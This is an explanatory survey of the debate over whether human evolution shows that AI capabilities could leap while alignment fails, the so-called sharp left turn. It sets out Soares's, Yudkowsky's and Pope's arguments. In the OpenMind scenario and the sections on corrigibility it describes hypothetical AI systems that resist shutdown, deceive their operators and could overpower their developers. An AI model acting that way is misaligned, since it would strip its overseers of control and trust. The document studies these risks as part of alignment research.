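# The 2022–2023 exchange over evolution and the sharp left turn

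## What was argued, by whom and in what order

The sharp left turn is a scenario in which an artificial intelligence becomes capable far beyond the tasks its developers trained it on, but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what those developers intend, does not keep pace. Nate Soares named the scenario in June 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. His central analogy was human evolution, in which natural selection shaped apes for reproduction, but the resulting humans went to the Moon and invented condoms. In 2023, Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human case had causes that AI development lacks, so forecasters can learn nothing from it. Several other writers then addressed whether the way humans arose gives any reason to expect that AI capabilities will leap and that alignment will then break.

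Nearly all the exchange took place on LessWrong, a public forum for essays on reasoning and AI risk, and on its research-oriented sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The participants wrote for readers who already knew the vocabulary, which comes from evolutionary biology and machine learning.

### Evolution and training as searches

Natural selection acts on inherited differences among members of a population. Variants whose bearers leave more surviving offspring become more common in the next generation, and mutation supplies new variants. Over many generations, this process can produce eyes, wings or large brains without any foresight. Writers on both sides of the exchange describe evolution as "optimizing" for something, meaning that this process tends to increase some quantity.

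The quantity they usually name is inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. Each of an animal's offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting a given gene from it, and each of its full sibling's offspring has a one-quarter chance of carrying that gene. Suppose a gene leads an animal to give up one offspring of its own so that its sibling can raise three more. On average, the gene loses half a copy and gains three quarters, so it spreads. Biologists use inclusive fitness to keep track of these gains and losses, but no ape has ever calculated it.

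Developers train neural networks by a different search. A network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. The standard training method, gradient descent, typically starts from random weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and uses calculus to find, for every weight at once, which direction of small change would reduce the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process many times. In symbols, each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. Participants in the exchange often write SGD, for stochastic gradient descent, because in practice each step estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples.

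Although selection tries variants blindly while gradient descent computes which way to go, and they differ in many other ways, the comparison was attractive because both shape a system through its performance. If two animals ate exactly the same meals, one out of hunger and the other out of a reasoned wish to spread its genes, they would leave the same number of young, so selection would favor neither. Likewise, two networks can give identical answers throughout training and still behave differently once the situation changes.

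Inner misalignment occurs when a trained system ends up with goals other than the one its training selected for. Humans are the standard example. People who understand what fitness is use contraception anyway, and, as Soares puts it, they will fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food.

### Outer and inner loops

Human history also involved two processes, one inside the other, a feature that ordinary AI training does not obviously share. Evolution is the slow outer loop, which changes genomes from generation to generation. It produced brains that learn, and very little of what people know is in their genes. Learning is the fast inner loop, which changes what each person knows and wants between birth and death.

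In a footnote to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope identifies the brain as the inner optimizer and its loss function as the combination of reward circuitry and predictive processing that drives learning. Inclusive genetic fitness is not part of that function. Other writers call the inner optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

It is less clear what the two loops are in the case of AI. In the argument that Pope set out to refute, gradient descent is the outer loop, and training at some point creates a different, inner process that gains abilities faster than gradient descent can instill them, much as civilization advanced faster than the genome. Pope considers human learning within one lifetime a far better guide to AI training than evolution. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell compares evolution to the technology economy and the AI research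 industry. The participants therefore do not always use the same analogy, and some of their disagreements are about which AI process to compare with which biological one.

### The leap and the failure

A fast takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capabilities, whatever happens to alignment. A sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail. According to LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* entry, capabilities generalize across many domains while the alignment properties that held at earlier stages do not. If an AI became vastly more capable within a month and still did what its developers intended, that would be a fast takeoff but not a sharp left turn.

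Soares also distinguishes his scenario from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. He counts this as one way the turn could happen. But he notes that humans outstripped the other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them. He means something closer to intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

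Pope uses the term more narrowly, which has probably caused some confusion. He opens with "the sharp left turn in AI capabilities" and later writes of evolution's "combined sharp left turn and alignment failures", as if the failures were separate. He often uses the phrase to mean only the leap in capabilities. He allows that AI could advance very fast. One section of his essay is headed "Fast takeoff is still possible", and he names AIs that contribute to AI research and AIs that deliberately seek out new training data as two routes to it. But he argues that human evolution is no evidence for either half of Soares's scenario.

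The exchange covered two questions, whether capabilities jump and whether goals carry over when they do. Participants appealed to evolution on both, but someone can accept the claim about capabilities and reject the one about goals, or the reverse. Each question also has a historical part, about what happened to humans, and an inferential part, about what follows for AI.

Soares argues that human capabilities jumped, that human goals diverged from genetic fitness, and that AI will repeat this pattern. Cannell accepts the human jump but calls it an enormous success for alignment, since humans have multiplied far beyond any other great ape. Pope accepts both of Soares's historical claims, and in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* he even writes of "near-total misalignment" between inclusive genetic fitness and human values. But he rejects the inference from either claim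 to AI.

One could also expect no jump and still fear the wrong goals, since an AI might improve in small steps for years while pursuing something its developers never intended. An argument against sudden leaps is therefore not enough to show that alignment is easy, and progress could still be sudden even if goals carry over well.

### The authors

In 2022 Soares headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Soares calls the chance that such AI kills humanity "very large". He presented his essay as a sketch. He split it off from a longer piece with the help of his colleague Rob Bensinger, told readers he was not terribly happy with it, and said at one point that he was summarizing his view instead of arguing for it. His critics have had to reconstruct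 part of the argument.

Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University when he wrote his reply. He had come from physics and applied mathematics and, according to the university's February 2024 profile *The conscience of AI*, began his studies worried about where AI was heading. By the time of the profile, he put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1 percent and worried more about censorship and who would control the technology. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced him as a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach to alignment that looks for what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. That background helps explain why he objects to evolution as a model but draws freely on other comparisons between humans and AIs.

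Of the remaining participants, Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and Jan Kulveit leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems at Charles University in Prague. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies the brain to learn what it implies about the safety of future AI. Cannell and Kaj Sotala have long contributed to LessWrong.

### The prize

Pope's essay might have remained one forum post among many but for a contest. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization and a major funder of work on AI risk, opened its AI Worldviews Contest on March 10, 2023. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays that would influence the organization's views on either of two questions:

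- What is the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by January 1, 2043? They described AGI as, roughly, AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less.
- If AGI arrives by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of such a system?

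Pope's essay, posted a month after the launch, bears mainly on the second. The organization set aside $225,000 for six winners and received 135 submissions. On September 29, 2023, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that Pope had won one of two first prizes of $50,000 each. The other went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years.

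Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that they had liked some entries for arguing crisply toward conclusions the judges rejected. He did not say which, so the prize does not show that they thought Pope was right. The organization has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Schukraft's announcement.

Mowshowitz and Kulveit both said they replied because of the prize. Kulveit thought part of the essay was misleading about evolutionary history, and that the award had made it visible enough to need a full answer.

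### The main texts in order

Not everyone who took up the scenario argued about evolution. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page also lists a two-part attempt by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and others, from August and November 2022, to break Soares's claim into its component mechanisms and to ask how alignment techniques would fare against it. The texts that carried the dispute over evolution are these, with exact posting dates from LessWrong where it lists them:

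- June 2022: Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, in which he cites human evolution as a case of capabilities generalizing further than alignment.
- June 15, 2022: Soares publishes *A central AI alignment problem*, which sets out his case that capabilities will outrun alignment.
- Later in 2022: Pope publishes his first post against the analogy, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment*, on the narrower point that the gap between human values and genetic fitness reveals little about the values AI training will produce.
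- April 11, 2023: Pope publishes *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which adds his case that human culture explains the jump.
- September 29, 2023: Open Philanthropy awards that essay a first prize.
- October 5, 2023: Mowshowitz replies that Pope's central claim is false or at least strongly overstated.
- October 9, 2023: Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes Pope's account of how humans came to leap ahead.
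- October 12, 2023: Cannell publishes *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, which drew 90 comments but only 29 points in readers' votes, against 214 for Pope's essay.
- Late 2023: Sotala argues that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and was never itself the target, so that humans have mostly kept the goals evolution gave them.
- January 28, 2025: Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, offers a different analogy in its place, and comes out mostly pessimistic.

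## Soares's case that capabilities will outrun alignment

Soares wrote his essay to draw new researchers to a technical problem he thought almost nobody was working on. He expects some team will eventually have an AI that works well far outside its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. It probably would not need training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

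Soares presents the sharp left turn as the default outcome, but not an unavoidable one. He thinks the problem is about as hard as mastering any scientific field, except that people probably have to master it before they have much experience working with AGIs. He calls the search for provable safety guarantees silly, and would count an AGI as "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

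### The OpenMind example

Soares invents a team called OpenMind to show how a developer could miss the problem. Its researchers train AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, and get them to pursue an objective described in English. They train a system to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. They stop it from strip-mining the landscape in the building game Minecraft, so that it learns to keep its side effects small. They also train it on moral dilemmas, which it learns to answer as well as any other kind of question. The team concludes that alignment was easy.

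Then the system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it both to accept shutdown and not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, but only the second kind of training carries over to the new circumstances. The system starts trying to avoid shutdown, and deceives its operators when that is useful.

Yudkowsky explains in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* why he thinks OpenMind could not wait to notice the failure and then train it away. Nobody can run an AI capable of killing its operators, check whether it does so, and then correct it. Alignment training therefore has to happen while the system is too weak to be dangerous, and its effects have to hold in conditions the training never included. Some problems may also be invisible during that training. For instance, a system has no real option of overpowering its developers until it is capable enough to succeed.

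### Why capabilities generalize

Soares expects training against wishful thinking to last and training for shutdown to fail. He thinks they differ because good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system tends toward from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. An AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks. Wishful thinking, for example, is a handicap in chess, engineering and running a company, so training in any of them tends to remove it.

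He adds that a simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out bags of apples. He also uses this structure to explain why natural selection could produce general intelligence without foresight. A system need not go far down the well to become formidable, since humans vastly outperform chimpanzees while still reasoning quite badly by any absolute standard.

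Soares asserts that this well exists more than he demonstrates it. One reader commented that he had looked for such a foundation in probability theory, the scientific method and several other places, and each time had found less than he expected. The argument can hold despite some of this doubt, because it requires only that many kinds of training push a system toward broadly useful ways of thinking, not a finished theory of perfect reasoning. But the sharpness of the turn depends on how strong that push is, which the arithmetic comparison does not establish.

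### Why goals do not follow

The well has what Soares calls a free parameter, namely what the AI is optimizing for. A formula from decision theory, which he does not use, makes the idea more precise. An ideal agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes that action, and U(*s*) is how much it values that outcome. Better thinking improves P and the search for good actions. It works equally well whatever U is, and Soares sees no comparably strong pull that would bring U into line with what the developers want.

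Yudkowsky makes his version of the argument in the MIRI list. When a system has a false belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". The prediction fails, the loss rises, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Training corrects a faulty method of forming beliefs in the same way. But a goal that differs from the intended one only outside the training cases produces no error to correct.

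Suppose developers want an AI to collect keys, and in the training games every key is red and nothing else is. A system that pursues keys and one that pursues red objects will behave identically and get the same scores, so those scores won't lead gradient descent to favor either. The system that pursues red objects need not have any false beliefs, and it may later understand that its developers meant keys. If it had instead believed that keys pass through walls, it would have failed the first time it acted on that belief.

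More varied training would separate keys from red objects, so developers can sometimes correct a goal, but they have to anticipate which differences will matter. Yudkowsky adds that human ratings are unreliable even for the cases people examine, because raters make systematic errors and an answer that fools them scores as well as a good one.

Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, objected to Soares in conversation that if developers could evaluate outcomes well, every training step would carry a little information about what to aim for as well as how to achieve it, so they could train until the system was both capable and aligned. In a follow-up essay on other researchers' plans, Soares answers that this assumes all the capability comes from training. He expects much of it to come from elsewhere, just as many modern human abilities come from culture and textbooks rather than the genome.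 His case therefore also depends on this expectation. If nearly all of an AI's gains do come through training that its developers control, Hebbar's objection still largely holds.

In a comment under Soares's essay, well before he wrote his own, Pope questioned the claim that alignment lacks an attractor like the one for capabilities. He agreed that willingness to accept correction generalizes badly, but he suspected that learning systems tend to converge on similar ways of weighing conflicting values, and that this attractor is stronger than the one for capabilities. Bensinger, who had helped with the essay, allowed in the comments that human values might have a basin, but a tiny one. He compared capabilities to the Grand Canyon and alignment with human values to a teacup. Something that lands partway down either will roll to the bottom, but the canyon is much easier to hit.

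### Why a capable system would resist its limits

The argument needs a further step to explain why a system with an unintended goal would have a reason to fight its developers. That step rests on instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it helps with something else. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, or, as Yudkowsky puts it in the MIRI list, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". A system that understands this has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody trained it to value survival.

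Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to bring it about. He compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system the general rules of arithmetic, except that 222 + 222 must equal 555. Training might make the exception hold on familiar problems, but the system would very probably apply the general rules to unfamiliar ones. Soares expects the limits that OpenMind trained into its system, which he calls "alignment patches", to fail in the same way.

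Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was among the first to comment on Soares's essay, questioned the timing of this step. He granted that accurate thinking may have a logical structure, and that the coherent pursuit of goals, which includes avoiding shutdown, may have another. But he asked why an AI would not come close to mastering scientific reasoning well before it became that coherent about its goals. Even if the two are fundamentally the same thing, he argued, the exchange rate between them matters. Someone before the Industrial Revolution might have reasoned that because matter and energy are equivalent, and people would soon command enormous amounts of energy, they would soon create enormous amounts of matter. The equivalence is real, but by E = mc², creating one kilogram of matter takes about 90 million billion joules.

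Ngo's question exposes a gap in the argument. The only reason Soares's essay gives for expecting superhuman scientific skill and a strong tendency to resist shutdown to arrive together is its claim that both belong to the same well. If the skill arrives long before the tendency, developers could use such systems to work on alignment while the systems still accept correction.

### What evolution contributes

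Soares uses human evolution partly as a precedent for a sudden leap in capabilities. People often tell him that before any small team has a world-threatening AI, a large actor such as a government will have a slightly weaker one and could use it to keep the small team's AI in check. He replies that in the only real example of intelligence being developed, capabilities rose sharply. Humans with machines far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. He lists common rejoinders, including that culture gave humans their power and that nothing already embedded in human culture could make a similar leap, but he declines to argue the point further.

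Matthew Barnett, another commenter, objected that humanity is a species, not an individual, and that no single ape outcompeted all the others and took over the world. The precedent therefore suggests that a population of AIs could overtake humanity, not that one AI could. This weakens Soares's answer about the large actor and the small team. It weakens the rest of his case less, because a whole population of AIs with the wrong goals would not be much safer.

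Soares also uses evolution as a precedent for goals failing to carry over, and the standard example is contraception. He adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire their brains so that they enjoy food only to the extent that it helps them reproduce. If he is right about this, which Cannell and others dispute, people are an example of capabilities carrying over while goals do not.

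In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky also draws a lesson from the timing. By his rough figures, farming came some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and even then it did not immediately break the link with fitness. A rapid burst of technology, including contraception, broke it later. He expects an AI's alignment to fail in the same way, with many safeguards failing at about the same time after seeming to work for a long period.

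Another commenter pointed out that natural selection was not an attempt to align anyone, so its failure to do so reveals little about how developers would fare if they tried. Bensinger replied that selection was not directed at chess or nuclear physics either, yet humans are good at both. Selection shaped apes' motives and abilities equally without foresight, and the abilities generalized far better. The commenter accepted this as a strong version of the argument, but said it showed only that alignment does not come by default. This is a much weaker conclusion than saying that alignment is hard for people who work on it, or that current approaches will fail.

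Elsewhere, Soares uses evolution only to illustrate the mechanism. In his follow-up, he imagines someone who scans mammals' brains throughout their evolution and plans to correct their hunger drive once the animals can understand fitness. The scans work well up to the primates, and the observer has more or less decoded the visual cortex. Then the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, and the observer can no longer tell from the scans what they are thinking. The story illustrates how tools for reading an AI's thoughts might fail after a long run of success, but it is not evidence that they will.

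### The argument without evolution

None of the main steps in Soares's argument has a premise about apes. In remarks on Twitter that a reader copied into the comments on Soares's essay, Ronny Fernandez said he likes the evolutionary analogies only as illustrations and doubts that they convinced the people who use them. His own argument is that a search has many ways to arrive at ideal agency, which has a short description and many workable approximations, but is unlikely to find human values or corrigibility by luck, because they need long descriptions.

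Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also separates Soares's reasoning from the evolution analogy. On his reading, an AI that can invent ideas, keep the sound ones and build on them will create situations that its training never covered. It can still test its beliefs against the world in those situations, but there is no comparable test of whether its values are good.

Without evolution, the argument still gives reasons to think that capabilities could generalize further than alignment. But it loses its only observed case and most of its support for the claims that the leap will be sharp and that the failure is predictable, not merely possible. Yudkowsky relies on evolution more heavily than Fernandez does. In the MIRI list he complains that critics dismiss the one known instance of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. He and Soares kept the comparison in their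 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement to the book, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, justifies the comparison by arguing that natural selection and gradient descent both blindly adjust inner parameters to produce outward behavior. A critical post, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, calls the comparison the book's primary argument against alignment by gradient descent and proposes replacing natural selection with breeding.

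In his best-known comment on Soares's essay, Ngo wrote that AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences. If training resembled evolution in every relevant respect, it would presumably end the same way. So even if Soares has described the human case correctly, it cannot show whether a proposal makes good use of a difference. Ngo asked Soares to name the biggest differences, and to say whether raising a child would also count as a real example of developing intelligence.

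Soares had already conceded in the essay that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance. In the follow-up, an imaginary opponent, loosely based on Ngo and the researcher Rohin Shah, suggests that a little cleverness in training might be enough. Soares answers that he has considered many clever ideas, expects them to fail, and would like to hear specific ones. That is a reasonable request, but it moves the dispute from evolution to the merits of particular methods, which Ngo thought should be the focus.

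### What would count against the thesis

Soares's argument does not rely on recursive self-improvement, so it would not be refuted if AIs never redesigned themselves. He also would not change his mind because a language model answered moral questions well, since knowing what people consider right is a capability, and he expects capabilities to generalize. He compares this to chimpanzees following human cues more easily than squirrels do. That does not mean that chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be more likely than similarly enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger drives for the sake of fitness.

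Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If language models are about equally likely to give good moral answers whether alignment is going to hold or fail, those answers shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. In the follow-up, Soares complains about people who promise to reconsider if language models turn out to be strangely bad at ethics, which his view never predicted.

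In a footnote to the original essay, Soares himself raises the objection that his view is unfalsifiable. He answers that he is naming in advance some things he would not count as evidence against him, not planning to ignore evidence. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he cannot specify the thresholds and hopes to recognize them when he sees them. A full superintelligence without a turn would convince him he was wrong, but too late to affect what he works on. He admits that his view has the "inconvenient property" that people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available.

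This only partly answers the charge of unfalsifiability. The thesis is falsifiable in principle because it makes a definite prediction about what happens at the turn, and Soares has a good reason for discounting moral quizzes. But unless he states a threshold beforehand, he can discount any amount of good behavior by saying that the turn has not come yet.

Another commenter suggested asking whether capabilities arrive gradually, which is easier to observe. If they do, developers could correct each failure as it appears and keep training a system to accept correction as it improves. But the commenter added that at some level of capability, people can no longer tell whether an AI's output is aligned and so cannot correct it, however slowly the system reached that level.

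## Pope's case that human culture explains the jump

Pope fully developed the reply about culture that Soares had declined to argue over. He attributes the human jump to culture rather than to a sudden improvement in brains. On his account, people began to pass on some of what they had learned, which let knowledge build up over generations.

### Learning that dies with the animal

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope follows one generation of an animal species from birth to death. The animals learn throughout their lives, together taking many billions of small learning steps. Then they die and their learning is lost, while natural selection slightly shifts the mix of genes in the species. Only genes pass to the next generation, so each newborn starts from about the same place as its distant ancestors did.

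Humans go through the same cycle, except that each generation teaches the next some of what it has learned. Pope compares this cultural transmission to knowledge distillation, in which developers train one neural network on the outputs of another. Children learn from better material than their parents had, add to it, and leave their own children something better still. Within-lifetime learning is much faster than natural selection, so passing on even a little of it speeds up overall progress.

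Pope claims in his essay that other animals lose all their learning at death, which is too strong, since many young animals learn from their parents. In the comments, he restated the point, saying that what matters is whether each generation passes on more than the one before. A lion cub that watches its mother hunt has an advantage over a cub with only its genes, but that advantage stays the same over the centuries, while human knowledge keeps growing.

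In Pope's account, the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly as they became larger or more efficient, and for a long time this made little difference to how the species lived. Once knowledge could accumulate, human abilities rose very rapidly with the same brains. Pope infers that AI forecasters should look at how a single brain's ability changes with its size and design, and he considers that relation continuous. He also attributes the breadth of human ability to culture, because traditions, and later science, kept widening the range of what there was to learn. He therefore sees no reason to expect an AI to become suddenly more general without training data to match.

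Pope offers little direct evidence that individual brains improved smoothly. One commenter supported him by citing tests from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, in which young children did better on average than young chimpanzees only on tasks they could solve by imitating someone. Another found Pope's view likely but wanted it hedged, because no observation has ruled out a small change in the brain's design as the cause of the breadth of human abilities.

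A third commenter asked how capable a species would eventually become if parents could magically give their young everything they knew. Meerkats would probably still live like ordinary meerkats, only perhaps 30% better at it. The commenter called this limit the species' knowledge ceiling and doubted that it rose smoothly during human evolution. This is a serious difficulty for Pope, because if the ceiling rose sharply at some point, brains did cross a threshold, and culture merely made the effect visible. The commenter thought Pope's account fit the agricultural and industrial revolutions, when brains had no time to change much, better than it fit the few hundred thousand years before them.

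### The arithmetic

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.26 billion updates per generation (Pope gives roughly 1.2 billion), while natural selection makes one update to the species' genes. He also assumes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters humanity's lasting stock of knowledge. Culture would then make the equivalent of about 126,000 updates for each genetic update, which Pope rounds to 100,000 times faster.

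Writing out the sum makes its assumptions easier to see:

speed ratio = *r* × *T* × *f* × *w*

Pope sets *r*, the number of brain updates per second, at 2; *T*, the length of a generation in seconds, at 6.3 × 10⁸; *f*, the fraction of learning that lasts, at 10⁻⁴; and *w*, the worth of one brain update measured in genetic updates, at 1.

Pope thinks that setting *w* at 1 if anything favors evolution, because the brain probably has the better learning method. That is hard to defend when comparing individual updates. One genetic update reflects births and deaths across a whole species and can shift many genes at once, while half a second of one person's learning may only slightly improve their memory of where a door is. So *w* could be far below 1, but it would have to fall to about 1/126,000 for genes to keep pace with culture. If a brain update were worth a thousandth of a genetic one, culture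 would still move about 126 times faster.

The calculation also compares one person's learning with a change in an entire species. Ten thousand people make ten thousand times as many brain updates as one person. Much of this learning is duplicated, since every child learns to walk, for example. If everyone learned exactly the same things, counting a single brain would be correct. To the extent that people discover different things and share them, Pope understates the speed of culture, so this simplification is more likely to hurt his case than to help it.

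The transmission rate, *f*, is a guess, and it could also be a thousand times too high without reversing the result. If *f* and *w* were both about 350 times too high, the advantage would vanish, which is possible because nobody has measured either one. The conclusion would still hold, because it does not depend on this calculation. People went from the first powered airplane flight to the Moon in 66 years, a little over three of Pope's generations, with almost the same genes.

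A subtler problem is that *f* has to count only knowledge that is both new and lasting. A mother who teaches her daughter to make exactly the hand axe her own mother taught her to make has passed on a lot of knowledge but added none. If everyone in a species does this, *f* is zero, and no number of brain updates will make up for it. Pope's calculation therefore gives the speed of culture once knowledge has begun to build up, but does not explain why this began in one species.

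In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes finds a related gap in Pope's case. He divides progress into producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those, and argues that Pope explains only the first part. People who could pass on everything but could not tell sound ideas from foolish ones would hand down both, and their descendants would not get to the Moon. Byrnes also denies that the human jump was a single event. People are still inventing ideas and building on the ones that work, and he expects the next 100,000 years to bring even greater surprises than the last 100,000 did. If he is right, a new ability to pass on knowledge can explain when the rise in human capabilities began, but not why it has continued for so long.

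### The missing reserve

Pope's figure of roughly a billion measures the learning in a lifetime, which death used to erase. His figure of 100,000 measures how much faster culture moves than genes, even though nearly all of that learning is still lost. He treats the learning as a reserve that built up because natural selection couldn't use it. In a later comment under Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he estimated that releasing this reserve provided about nine orders of magnitude (a factor of a billion) of "more effectively leveraged optimization power".

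Pope argues that AI development has no comparable reserve. To build one up, a developer would have to run billions of learning steps in each of many small systems, delete them all, make one small change to the design and start again. Capabilities would then be bound to jump once the systems found a way to pass something on to their successors. But this would be a terrible way to gain capability. Developers get far more from putting most of their computing power, or compute, into one large model, in which gradient descent keeps building on its earlier steps. In Pope's view, they have therefore already made the change that produced the human jump.

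Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a training method with two nested loops that spent 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute. Even the original ratio was far smaller than the billion-to-one ratio Pope describes for human evolution.

Developers do throw some learning away, because they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times more compute than the last, so recovering the earlier work would not add much. A short calculation bears him out. If every model uses *k* times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used

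1/*k* + 1/*k*² + 1/*k*³ + … = 1/(*k* − 1)

of what the newest one uses. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. At that rate the earlier models add up to about 1% of the newest. With tenfold growth they come to 11%, and with doubling they equal it.

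GPT-5 broke the pattern, and the discarded share rises when growth stalls. But a company that had trained ten earlier models as large as its latest one would have discarded ten times the latest model's compute, a ratio still 100 million times smaller than a billion.

Pope was less successful with a guess about experiments. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, which let it avoid extensive tuning at full size. Pope doubted that all the compute OpenAI spent on tuning GPT-4's design and training would add up to as much as the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the division for three companies in later years:

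| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs | Other spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

These figures do not cover GPT-4, and the other spending includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as tuning. Denain and Wu also measured money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in computation is probably smaller. Still, the figures suggest that Pope's guess describes the industry poorly. This weakens his argument only slightly, because a reserve of about ten times the final run is far smaller than one of a billion times. Researchers also apply lessons from the experiments to the next model, so not all of that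 work is wasted.

What a model learns while people are using it is a better candidate for an unused reserve. Models can learn within a conversation but generally lose that learning when it ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. One reader, summarizing Pope, answered that developers used far more compute to train models than to run them, so preserving all of this learning would not create anything stronger than gradient descent. That answer depends on how companies divide their compute between training and running models, and the reader said only that it held "at least currently".

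Another commenter suggested that the reserve might consist of knowledge instead of computation. Models have already read much of what humanity has written, but perhaps without understanding it deeply enough to combine insights reliably. A model that reached that level of understanding could gain a great deal at once from the same text. A third commenter replied that developers would use earlier models to sort the good text from the bad, which would spread the gain over several generations of models. Pope's calculations do not settle this, because they cover only how much compute developers have wasted. He allows that AI could take off quickly by other routes, but he expects none to release as much at once as human culture did.

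### Ngo's earlier version

Ngo had raised this idea in late 2021, in a text conversation with Yudkowsky about the difficulty of alignment that Soares moderated. Yudkowsky had argued that anyone who learned more about how general intelligence works would predictably lose faith in estimating the compute an AI needs from the computation in human brains. Ngo offered his own experience with a different biological analogy as a counterexample. He had once found it fairly compelling that humans took off by biological standards and so AIs would too. After looking into how humans diverged from chimpanzees, he concluded that part of the human rise came from a sharp cultural shift that would be absent from AI training.

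Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have advantages humans lacked. Nobody can enlarge a brain or join several together, but a developer may be able to run more of an AI. Ngo answered that a neural network could not easily use extra compute after training. That was a fair point in 2021, but it is weaker now that models get better answers by reasoning for longer.

Yudkowsky answered more broadly that complicated systems often contain thresholds. Human history had one in communication or culture, and he thought it was a mistake to assume that AI would have nothing similar. He said people imagine a smooth future for AI only because they do not yet know its story, and that they should "guess some weird thresholds will also pop up". This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, and it applies to Pope's essay too. But Yudkowsky does not identify a threshold here or give a reason to expect one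 as large as the human one.

Ngo then explained why he expected few. While AIs remain weaker than people in some respects, people will fill the gaps, which should smooth the effects of each advance. Early humans had nobody to do this for them. He argued that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had already had a culture they could learn from. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He also expected early AIs to have little effect on the economy, but he thought the smoothing would end once an AI could bypass human economies entirely.

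Ngo made a more modest claim than Pope, that culture caused part of the human rise and that this weakened the analogy. Pope argued that once the bottleneck is understood there is nothing else to explain, and that the analogy should be dropped.

### Whether Pope answered Soares

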